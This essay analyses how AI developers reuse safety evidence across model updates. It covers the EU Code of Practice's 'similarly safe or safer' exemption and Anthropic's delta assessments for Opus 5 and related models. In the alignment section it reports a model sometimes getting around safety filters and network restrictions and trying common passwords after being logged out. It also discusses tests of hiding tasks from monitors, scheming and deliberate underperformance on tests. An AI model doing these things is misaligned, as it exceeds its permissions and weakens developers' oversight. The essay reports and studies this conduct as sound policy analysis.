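*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a useful check on whether one study's result can support the next step in an argument. The two must match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or the argument needs a separate justification for the gap. Reynolds warns that a shared phrase such as "the model" can hide a mismatch. Further training changes the object, a new filter changes the conditions, and opening a model to the public changes the population of users.

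If a developer replaces the filter that screens a model's answers but leaves the weights alone, earlier tests of the model without a filter still apply, because nothing they measured has changed. The developer has to repeat any test that ran through the old filter, especially attempts by a red team (people paid to get around the safeguards).

Some evidence about other safeguards can carry over too, if the developer collected it separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that does this for account bans. In the main test, the developer tells red-team members when they would have been banned and adds the time they would have needed to get new accounts. A separate team measures that time by trying to evade the identity checks. A new filter doesn't affect this measurement, but it may trigger fewer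 bans, so the developer still has to repeat the main test.

A new system prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can affect every answer. When Ibrahim and colleagues made two models warmer with a system prompt instead of training, errors again rose, by up to 14 points, though less consistently. Tests run with the old prompt therefore need to be repeated.

Further post-training changes the weights but keeps the same base model, which is the product of a long initial training on text. Post-training turns that base model into a usable assistant. Evidence about the initial training still applies, such as records of which dangerous documents the developer removed from the text. Evidence about capability may still apply if testers tried hard to bring out everything the old model could do, for instance by training a copy to comply with all requests. A short refresh probably won't add much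 knowledge of chemistry, but months of reinforcement learning on scientific tasks might, and the developer should then repeat the capability tests.

Evidence about a model's propensities, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving, does not carry over to its successor, because post-training shapes these propensities. Old refusal rates, for example, are a poor guide to new ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors.

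When a developer trains a new base model, nearly all behavioural evidence becomes void or has to be gathered again, even if the training recipe is the same. Most of the evidence and material that still applies doesn't depend on the model: analyses of how an attacker would proceed, test questions, grading rules and identity checks. Developers still need to review the test questions, because a stronger model may find them too easy for the results to be informative. The old scores remain useful as the baseline's results, but they are not evidence about the successor.

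Google DeepMind has nevertheless extended a safety case to models that did not yet exist. Its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind applied the conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to measurable criteria. They also pointed out that the argument relied on the model lacking abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, that developers work to improve because they make models more useful. Four months is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic alone launched five models in the four months from 16 April 2026.

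New tools or wider access can invalidate evidence even when the weights are identical. The claim that a model cannot delete a customer's files because it can only write text no longer holds once the model can run commands on the customer's computer. Answers to chemistry questions without tools still measure what the model knows, but not what it can do with a browser and a laboratory's ordering system. The developer also needs to search for hazards again, because trace links cannot lead to claims that the old safety case never made.

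Wider access mainly affects evidence about misuse. If a model once limited to vetted companies is opened to everyone, evidence about the vetting no longer applies, and more people will look for ways around the remaining safeguards. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective as the number of attackers grows.

### A worked example

A developer might give a chatbot two more weeks of post-training to improve its spreadsheets and make it friendlier, without changing the base model, filters, tools or users. The table lists five claims from the old safety case.

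| Claim in the old case | Evidence | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even when trained to comply, the model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent | Trial with chemistry experts | Keep, after a quick check | The base model is the same, and the new training contains no chemistry. A rise in the automated chemistry scores would reopen the claim |
| The model refuses nearly all requests on a list of harmful ones | Automated test | Repeat | Post-training can change refusals |
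| The model rarely agrees with users' false medical beliefs | Simulated conversations | Repeat, with additions | A friendlier style may cause more agreement, so the new test should include distressed users |
| A banned user needs at least a week to get a new account | Test of the identity checks | Keep | The result does not depend on the model |
| Two months of public use have produced no serious incident | Incident records | Void | The record belongs to the old weights, and the developer cannot rerun it before release |

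The overall claim that the chatbot is acceptably safe depends on all five, so it remains unresolved until the results of the repeated tests are available. The developer also has to replace the incident record with other evidence, such as results from a limited release to a few users under close monitoring.

Not repeating the expert trial would save considerable money, because it is probably the most expensive item in the table, but it is also the item where a mistake could do the most harm. The developer should therefore run the cheap tests, including a few on behaviour that nobody expects to change, before deciding what to keep. If the refreshed model is worse at keeping personal data private, for example, then the training had effects that the developer's analysis did not predict. The developer would then need to recheck the reasoning behind the two "keep" marks, at least for the claim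 about nerve agents.

### Keeping the safety case current

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. Later that year, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed an answer in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a management system helps people revise the safety case systematically and automates part of the work. It links claims to the current state of the AI system in two ways. "Checkable" arguments can be compared with that state by software, and safety performance indicators are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, a claim that a monitor catches most attempts at fraud could be tied to a weekly detection rate. If the rate fell below an agreed level, the management system would alert the people responsible for the claim.

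Lee and colleagues build on this with a "continuous-evolution" pattern, a reusable outline for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. Its inputs are evaluation reports, results of repeated tests, performance indicators, incident trends and release records, all dated and traceable to earlier versions. The developer then makes three checks:

- The update followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes.
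- The new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one on safety benchmarks.
- The performance indicators are within limits that the developer set in advance.

The output is a revised safety case, with a record of who approved it and on what evidence.

The pattern is a reasonable outline, but it leaves the developer with the hardest decision, which is what old evidence an update invalidates. It therefore needs an accompanying change-impact analysis. The benchmark check would probably have passed most of the warm models if the developer had chosen the standard tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used. A test can also fail to find a significant decline because it is too small. On release day there are no indicators from public use of the new version, so the check on these indicators can at first draw only on internal trials or the old version's record.

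Neither proposal includes a trial on a real frontier update. According to Lee and colleagues, Cârlan's team demonstrated its system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Lee and colleagues' own case study uses a different pattern and involves no model update. It examines a government system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers of tenders, and compares this arrangement with two human reviewers on 200 synthetic cases.

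Lee and colleagues expect difficulties at scale, including too much incoming evidence, the computing needed to revise arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools. Doing the work by hand would be slow. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, and it covered one argument about one model.

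## The EU test for similarly safe or safer models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 organisations that have signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Following the Code is an accepted way to show compliance but not conclusive evidence of it, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

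The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models. Developers always have to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 2 relieves developers of some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a baseline, called a "safe reference model". Developers compare the models one risk at a time, so a new model could qualify for cyberattacks but not for manipulation, and a lower risk of cyberattacks could not make up for a higher risk of manipulation.

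### Which models can serve as the reference

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has received the report. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025.
- The developer has sufficient visibility into the model, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (the tools and access it has).
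- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The AI Office must have received the report before the model can become a reference, but does not have to approve the report. The Code also sets no minimum time in use, so a model could become the reference for another within days of its launch. A French reference system needs two years of good service.

The reference can be a model other than the predecessor, including another company's. Developers can presume sufficient visibility into their own models, and into any other model if they have everything they would need to assess it themselves, including the weights. In practice this favours established companies. A newcomer has no earlier models of its own, and although it can download an open-weight model, it may not know enough about the model's training to use it as a reference.

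### When a new model counts as similarly safe

A new model can pass only if the developer has first identified its risks in the ordinary way and does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario for how the harm could happen. For example, a new model might know no more chemistry than the reference model but be able to operate laboratory robots. It would create a materially different scenario if it might carry out a dangerous synthesis itself instead of explaining it to someone.

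The new model's scores on all relevant benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks can be lightweight, such as automatically graded question sets, but they must be at least state of the art, and the developer must make a serious effort to draw out the model's capabilities. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

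Most new flagship models would fail the benchmark condition, because developers usually release them for being more capable. Smaller and cheaper models are more likely to meet it, but even they may not clearly do so. For example, if the RNA test on which Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 counted as relevant to biological weapons, Anthropic would have to argue that the gain was minor and did not materially raise the risk.

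It isn't entirely clear which benchmarks are relevant. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, includes a requirement that the benchmarks measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The official text, which prevails, omits this requirement. Under the unofficial wording, a model that had become much better at programming could fail the test even for biological risk, whereas under the official text a developer can argue that programming scores are irrelevant to biological risk.

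The new model must also have no known differences from the reference, including in its safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If Anthropic wanted to claim similarly safe or safer status for Sonnet 5.5 on biological weapons, Opus 5 would be a better reference than Opus 5.5, because Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards. Anthropic would still need to compare Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5 on every relevant benchmark.

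The number of users may also matter, since the Code lists it among the sources of systemic risk. A much lower price could therefore count against a new model by attracting more users.

Finally, the developer must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or missing information about the reference. This is hard to reconcile with the allowance for a negligible margin of error. Suppose the reference scores 60% on a virology test that is accurate to within about three points. A developer might call a new model's score of 61% equal within the margin of error, but a safety margin for the same measurement error would require a score of 57% or lower. The Code gives no figure for either margin, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

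### What the status buys

| Ordinary duty | Effect of the status |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model before release | The duty falls away for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards | The duty falls away for the risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, for the developer's most capable models | The duty falls away if the model has the status for every identified risk |
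| Publish a summary of the model's report where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | The duty falls away |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, its general policy for managing these risks, where necessary | The duty falls away if all the company's models have the status |

The most useful exemption is probably the one from outside evaluation before release. According to the Code, evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is about four weeks, longer than the average gap between Anthropic's recent launches.

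The exemption from six-monthly updates matters less because it applies only to a developer's most capable models, and these can qualify as similarly safe or safer only if the reference model is about equally capable. The Code also waives the update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will follow within a month.

A model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for one risk at a time, but the exemption from publishing a summary covers the whole report and does not expressly require the model to qualify for every risk. A developer could try to withhold the summary for a model that qualified only for cyberattack risk, although this would hardly fit the purpose of the rule.

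The developer of a similarly safe or safer model must still identify and analyse its risks, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. Above all, the developer must still decide whether the new model's risks are acceptable, and give the AI Office a report that explains this decision and justifies calling the model similarly safe or safer. The developer therefore still has to make an absolute safety claim, but the comparison reduces how much outside checking that claim receives and how much the public learns about it.

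### Can one exempted model support the next?

Suppose outside experts evaluate model A, and the developer then releases model B without outside evaluation because B is similarly safe to A. Can B serve as the reference for model C?

On the ordinary meaning of the words, B can serve as a reference. A reference must have completed the full assessment process described in Measure 1.2, which every model must complete before release. The evaluation rules themselves excuse a similarly safe model from outside testing, so B has done everything the Code required of it and seems to qualify if the AI Office has received its report.

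The best argument against this comes from the end of Appendix 2. If B loses its status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. If parts are still outstanding, B arguably hasn't completed the process and so cannot be a reference.

The Code's purpose also supports the stricter reading. A recital requires signatories to interpret the rules in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code based on its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and the purpose. If the AI Office used the same method here, the surrounding text and the purpose would both count against chaining.

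The stricter reading seems better, because otherwise a single outside evaluation could support any number of later models. But the Code has no explicit ban, and a developer could reasonably defend the other reading. The AI Office could settle this by accepting as references only models that outside experts have evaluated for the risk in question. The developer could then still release C without outside testing, but would have to compare it with A.

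Developers can also reuse old evidence without claiming that a model is similarly safe or safer. Measure 1.2 does not require them to repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a Commission guideline on what counts as the same model in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under that guideline, whatever a developer later builds from the same large initial training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. An update that only adds post-training can therefore draw on earlier assessments of the same base model. But if the update materially changes what the model can do or how it tends to behave, the developer must complete a new full assessment process before releasing it, repeating any parts of earlier assessments that are no longer appropriate.

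For comparisons under Appendix 2, by contrast, "model" means a single version, so a developer cannot treat a whole family as one reference and pick the most favourable score from each member.

### When a reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status, for example when an incident gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer that relied on it for another model then has six months to find a different reference model or fulfil all the duties it had avoided, including outside evaluation.

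At the rate Anthropic replaces its Opus models, one of them could have three or four successors before the six-month deadline. By then the missing evaluation might concern a model that few people still use.

The developer has six extra months to carry out the missing checks, but during that time it may keep the model on the market only while it judges the risks acceptable. It must also update the model's report if something materially undermines the reasons for that judgment. The Code gives serious incidents with "a similar model" as an example, and its definition of similar models includes safe reference models.

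Chaining would lengthen the delay. If A loses its reference status, the six-month limit applies to B, which relied on A. C relied on B, so on a literal reading the six months for C begin only if B also loses its reference status. A new evaluation of B might take most of six months to show that B's risks were unacceptable, and the developer would then have another six months for C. But if the problem with A also gave reasonable grounds to doubt B, B would lose its reference status at once.

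### References from before the Code

Models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without being assessed under the Code. This is probably because no model had completed the Code's assessment process on the day the Code came out, so developers would have had no reference to use. The AI Act is also lenient with older models, giving developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

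The exception has no end date, but new flagship models can hardly benefit from it, because they would score far above anything from mid-2025. It is more useful for small models that are about as capable as the best models were then.

Those older models were not harmless. METR (2025) notes that the developer of Claude Opus 4, which predates the Code, added safeguards as a precaution because the model might have reached a threshold for biological risk. Opus 4 could be a legitimate reference for a new model with similar safeguards, but a bad one for an equally capable model that anyone could download, since users could remove the safeguards. The rule about known differences should exclude that comparison.

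The exception works worst for an old model that nobody examined closely. The developer has to show only that there are no reasonable grounds to doubt the old model, which is easier when fewer people have looked for problems. The developer also does not have to show that it would approve the old model today, although the European railway rules effectively require this for a reference system.

### What benchmarks miss

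The benchmark condition, which requires that scores not rise, works for capabilities. A lower score on a test of hacking skill, for example, means that the model is less able to carry out an attack. But the condition doesn't suit tests of honesty, where a lower score is worse. Taken literally, it would let a model pass because it had become less honest.

Even a correctly designed capability test gives little evidence about propensity. Two models might score the same on a test of deleting a monitoring log without leaving a trace, but one might delete the log whenever it interferes with a task, while the other asks for permission. For losing control of a model, one of the Code's four named risks, this difference in behaviour could matter more than a few points on the capability test. Standard tests similarly missed most of the harm in the warmer models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained.

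A model might score low because of a propensity, such as refusing the questions or recognising the test and deliberately doing badly. To prevent this, the Code requires developers to use the best available methods to bring out a model's full abilities and to limit deception during tests. METR warns more generally that benchmark scores don't map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm.

The rule about known differences mentions propensities, but it covers only differences that the developer knows about, so a developer that tested propensities lightly would have fewer differences to report. The Code partly addresses this by requiring some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Outside evaluators might find differences that the developer had missed, but "similarly safe or safer" status removes the duty to bring in such evaluators.

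### Reasons, criticism and use

The drafters' general reason for reducing duties is proportionality. Under one of the Code's recitals, developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate to a model's risks. In *EU AI Act*, the AI company Hugging Face welcomed the third draft for avoiding duplicate work on derived models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which its chairs and vice-chairs say that the chapter involved difficult trade-offs. They had assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They also worried that the Act's threshold, which is based on training compute, might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the best. It makes sense to give such models lighter duties, provided that someone checks whether this is justified.

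Critics doubt that the present system allows much checking. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have wide discretion, and that their biological evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers are not accountable for choices such as when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose them as choices. Both criticisms concern the wider rules, but they apply especially strongly to a test in which the developer picks the reference, the benchmarks and the margins.

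The AI Office can demand the documents behind a claim. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100.

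No developer is publicly known to have relied on the status, but this is weak evidence that none has. Developers justify their use of the status in a report to the AI Office that they do not have to publish, and the status can exempt them from publishing even a summary. METR's template includes the exemptions, so developers already have wording they could copy. The Commission could at least publish how many models have used the status, for which risks and with which reference models, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

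### Modified models in US state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) instead makes a developer's duties depend on how much a model has changed. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not set a threshold for substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law more closely, takes largely the same approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

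Under this approach, a developer can't avoid the report by showing that a substantially modified model is no riskier than the old one. But a small update may need no new report even if it makes the model more dangerous. For example, the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users might have fallen below a developer's threshold for a substantial modification.

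## How developers write delta assessments

Under its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a system card with each major new model, explaining how the model changes the latest assessment, if it does. The system cards therefore contain delta assessments, while the Risk Report is closer to a full reassessment.

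### Risk Reports and the updates between them

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For each threat it covers, a Risk Report must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The threats are help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it later departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it must record and report the change. This matters for system cards because they often refer to the Risk Report for details of the safeguards.

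The interval between full assessments is a compromise between frequency and thoroughness. Anthropic's earliest policy required a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. The company extended this to six months in 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

The first Risk Report under version 3 appeared in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found meaningfully new material on almost all of the second report's 186 pages, even though Anthropic had published several long system cards since February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes one example. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and this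 worsened its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A delta assessment that carries over the safeguards from an earlier model will also carry over any such fault.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 argues for eight main claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. One of its four arguments against hidden, severe misalignment is based on the company's experience with previous models. The main analysis concerns Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, and a section of about a page covers the other models.

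Some models also miss the full assessment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nine days before Opus 5 came out. The next report is not due until February 2027, and Opus 5.5 launched in September, so Opus 5 had only a delta assessment the whole time it was the newest Opus model.

### When a release requires an analysis

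Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to analyse a new model's risks between Risk Reports only in certain cases. Version 3.0, from February 2026, required this when Anthropic publicly deployed a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report. In May, Anthropic revised the rule to compare the new model with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, including in a system card.

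The revision changed the baseline for Opus 5. Under the February rule, Anthropic would have compared it with the models in the February Risk Report, the most capable of which was Opus 4.6. Opus 5 is substantially stronger than even Opus 4.8, which came after Opus 4.6, so Anthropic would almost certainly have had to publish an analysis. Under the revised rule, the baseline was Mythos 5, which had launched in June and was about as capable as Opus 5. The policy therefore probably did not require an analysis, but Anthropic published one anyway, as it says it may do voluntarily.

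The rule for public releases also depends only on capability, so a model that was no more capable than the last one but much more inclined to deceive its users would not trigger it. The rule for models used only internally depends on risk. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

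The first serious dispute about these rules concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic published a system card and a separate analysis of alignment risk the same day. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that this was too late, because some launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving them access was a public deployment, Anthropic should have published its analysis when their access began.

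Anthropic's policy did not define "public deployment". One commenter on the post thought it naturally meant that the general public could use the model, which they couldn't even after the announcement. But Anthropic had cited the rule in the Mythos Preview system card and had called the model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, which suggests that it considered the rule to apply. The commenter anticipated this point and suggested that the passage might be left over from an earlier card or release plan. The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke this rule. That seems right if the April release counted as public, since it is hard to see why access for over 40 further organisations would count when access for the launch partners did not.

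The case under the 30-day rule is weaker. The 30 days began when Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models, and the policy set no date for making that determination. Anthropic had been using the model internally since 24 February, so the earliest possible deadline was 25 March. The company rated the alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can disagree about whether that increase is significant.

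The author considers most of this a dispute over details, but the missing deadline is a real weakness in a system of delta assessments, because a developer can use a new model for months before asking whether the old assessment still covers it. In version 3.4, the 30 days still start from Anthropic's own determination.

### Claude Opus 5 and its comparators

The system card for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July 2026, shows how much a delta assessment depends on the choice of baseline. Opus 5 is an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic compared it with different models for different questions. Two of these models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

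| Question | Main comparator | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment risk | Fable 5 | No more capable overall, and no more concerning in its behaviour |
| Help with new biological weapons | Mythos 5 | Similar scores on automated tests, but weaker overall |
| Automating AI research | Mythos 5 | Comparable |
| Cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Stronger than Opus 4.8, weaker than Mythos 5 |
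| Refusing harmful requests | Opus 4.8 | Comparable |

Of these baselines, the one for cybersecurity supports Anthropic's conclusions most clearly. In one test, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, against 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5. Opus 5 was far more dangerous than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so a "no worse" argument based on that model would have failed. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 safeguards like those of Fable 5, except that it allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code so that programmers could fix their own. Because this exception departs from the baseline, it needs its own justification. Anthropic argues that attackers more often search compiled programs, for which the block remains.

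### A ranking based on three runs

In biology, Anthropic had much less evidence that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. It ran five automated tests but no expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities, and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic said it left these out because Opus 5 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos 5.

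The automated scores did not establish this. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, while human experts averaged 0.221. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Opus 5's best designs were about as good as Mythos 5's, and its typical designs were better. Opus 5 fell slightly behind on most measures only when both models had more time and could study earlier graded attempts.

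Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower because of how it worked on longer projects. In a small trial, a model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design project on its own. It had to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs, at different effort settings. One ended with 17 unranked designs, after the model gave up on telling the two proteins apart. The other produced no designs, and the model was silent for the last eight hours.

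Three runs are weak evidence. If the two models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, there would be a one in three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. The trial also used an early version of Opus 5, and later training could have changed the result. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale, but it saw the same fault in several other tasks, where Opus 5 spent hours debugging elaborate checks and ran out of time.

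The trial also may not have measured capability. Opus 5's excessive checking of its work looks more like a propensity than a lack of capability. A user who knew about it could tell the model to skip the checks, or could split the project into short tasks, at which Anthropic says the model excels. Anthropic warns that even experienced researchers find it hard to draw out everything a model can do for science. An uplift trial with skilled biologists could have shown whether people can work around the problem. Anthropic left out the uplift trial because it had already judged Opus 5 to be weaker, but that judgement rested largely on the behaviour the uplift trial would have tested.

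The ranking also mattered for the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protections as Opus 4.8, despite what it called significant capability gains, but launched Fable 5 with additional safeguards designed to block high-risk work in biology. Opus 5 therefore had Opus 4.8's level of protection while scoring roughly as well on tests as a more capable model. Showing that Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5 is not enough to justify this, because access to Mythos 5 is restricted. Anthropic also had to show that Opus 5 was weak enough for the lighter protections, and it relied on the same observations about long projects to do so.

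### Two index scores that are nearly equal

For AI research, Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5's score was the highest Anthropic had measured, but the company called the two scores statistically indistinguishable and did not count Opus 5 as a frontier model when it calculated the speed of progress.

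The intervals come from recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on which benchmarks are included. Opus 5 was scored on 40 benchmarks and Mythos 5 on 67. The intervals do not show whether the benchmarks measure what matters for research.

Anthropic fixed the index at 130 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, and the score of its best models has since risen by about 1.3 points a month. The interval for Opus 5 is 9.3 points wide, or roughly seven months of progress at that rate. The two models may well be equally capable, but the index could not have detected a lead equal to a month or two of progress.

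The conclusion about AI research rests on more than the index. Anthropic's policy sets an absolute threshold that a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 5 extensively for their work and found that it was nowhere near able to replace them, especially senior staff. Internal measures of research speed showed no sustained doubling due to AI, and no jump when staff began using Opus 5. This part of the card is close to a full reassessment, but outsiders cannot check it well because Anthropic publishes only some of the internal measures.

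Anthropic had to rely on such evidence partly because its older tests had become too easy. It once used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up research. Opus 5, like other recent models, beats the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic still reports the scores for comparison with earlier models, but they no longer support a claim that the model is below the threshold for dangerous ability.

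### The chain behind the alignment verdict

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not increase alignment risk. It gave three reasons: Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, it did not appear to have more concerning alignment properties, and its ability to act covertly gave Anthropic no reason to be less confident than it was with earlier models.

A good deal of evidence supported the second reason. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures of alignment. During internal use, it sometimes tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task, but this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. An intermediate version, after being logged out of a service, tried common passwords to get back in. Anthropic did not consider such behaviour a significant risk because the model was pursuing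 the user's task and not an aim of its own.

The third reason used the April model, Mythos Preview, as its baseline. In tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Opus 5 succeeded less often than Mythos Preview but more often than some models released since then, which makes it worse than those models on this point. This is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is no higher than it was in April, but it would not support the claim that Opus 5 is no worse than every recent model in every respect.

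The conclusion also depends on two earlier documents: Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, and the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which updated it.

| Document | Conclusion on alignment risk | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Opus 5, 24 July | Not increased | New tests, and both documents below |
| System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | New evidence, and the April update |
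| Alignment Risk Update for Mythos Preview, 7 April | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A longer analysis, including experience with earlier models |

To check the verdict on Opus 5, a reader has to combine its assessment with two earlier documents. For example, Anthropic says that its background expectations are "largely unchanged" from those documents, and that it monitors the internal use of Opus 5 with the system it described in April. If that system had a blind spot in April, it probably still had one in July, and comparing the two models would not reveal it.

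Errors can also enter in the middle of the chain. The summary of the Fable 5 card at first gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this wording error in the summary on 25 June, 16 days after the model's launch. Anyone who had used the summary as a baseline before then would have started from the wrong rating.

A new Risk Report gives Anthropic a new baseline for later delta assessments. The August report, published three weeks after the launch of Opus 5, raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2* (2026) reported. The next frontier model's card used that rating as its starting point. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, refers to the August report for the reasons. Regular full reports thus limit how many updates rely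 on one old analysis, although six months is enough time for quite a few.

### How Sonnet 5 changes with the comparator

Two comparisons of the same model can give opposite results. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5's alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, but found that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, and broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its ability to help with new biological weapons.

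Sonnet 5 is therefore riskier than Sonnet 4.6 but adds no new capability compared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic cited its position below the frontier to justify omitting the biological tests with human participants. A bank replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 needs the comparison between those two models to know what will change in its own systems. When Anthropic estimates the worst its models could do, it is more interested in whether Sonnet 5 can do anything that a stronger model couldn't do already.

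But the frontier comparison leaves out price and access. Anthropic advertises Sonnet 5 as having nearly Opus-level intelligence at the lower Sonnet price, which could give many more people access to existing capabilities.

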